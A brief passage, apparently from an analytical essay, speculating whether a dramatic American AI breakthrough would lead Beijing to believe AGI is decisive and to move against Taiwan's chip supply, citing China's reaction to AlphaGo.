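A larger shock might convince Beijing that AGI is near and decisive, which would raise q from 9 percent to about the alarmed view's 50 percent. But the Chinese government responded to AlphaGo by investing in its own AI, and it could do so again. An American breakthrough dramatic enough to change Xi's mind might also come so late that cutting off Taiwan's chips could no longer stop AGI.
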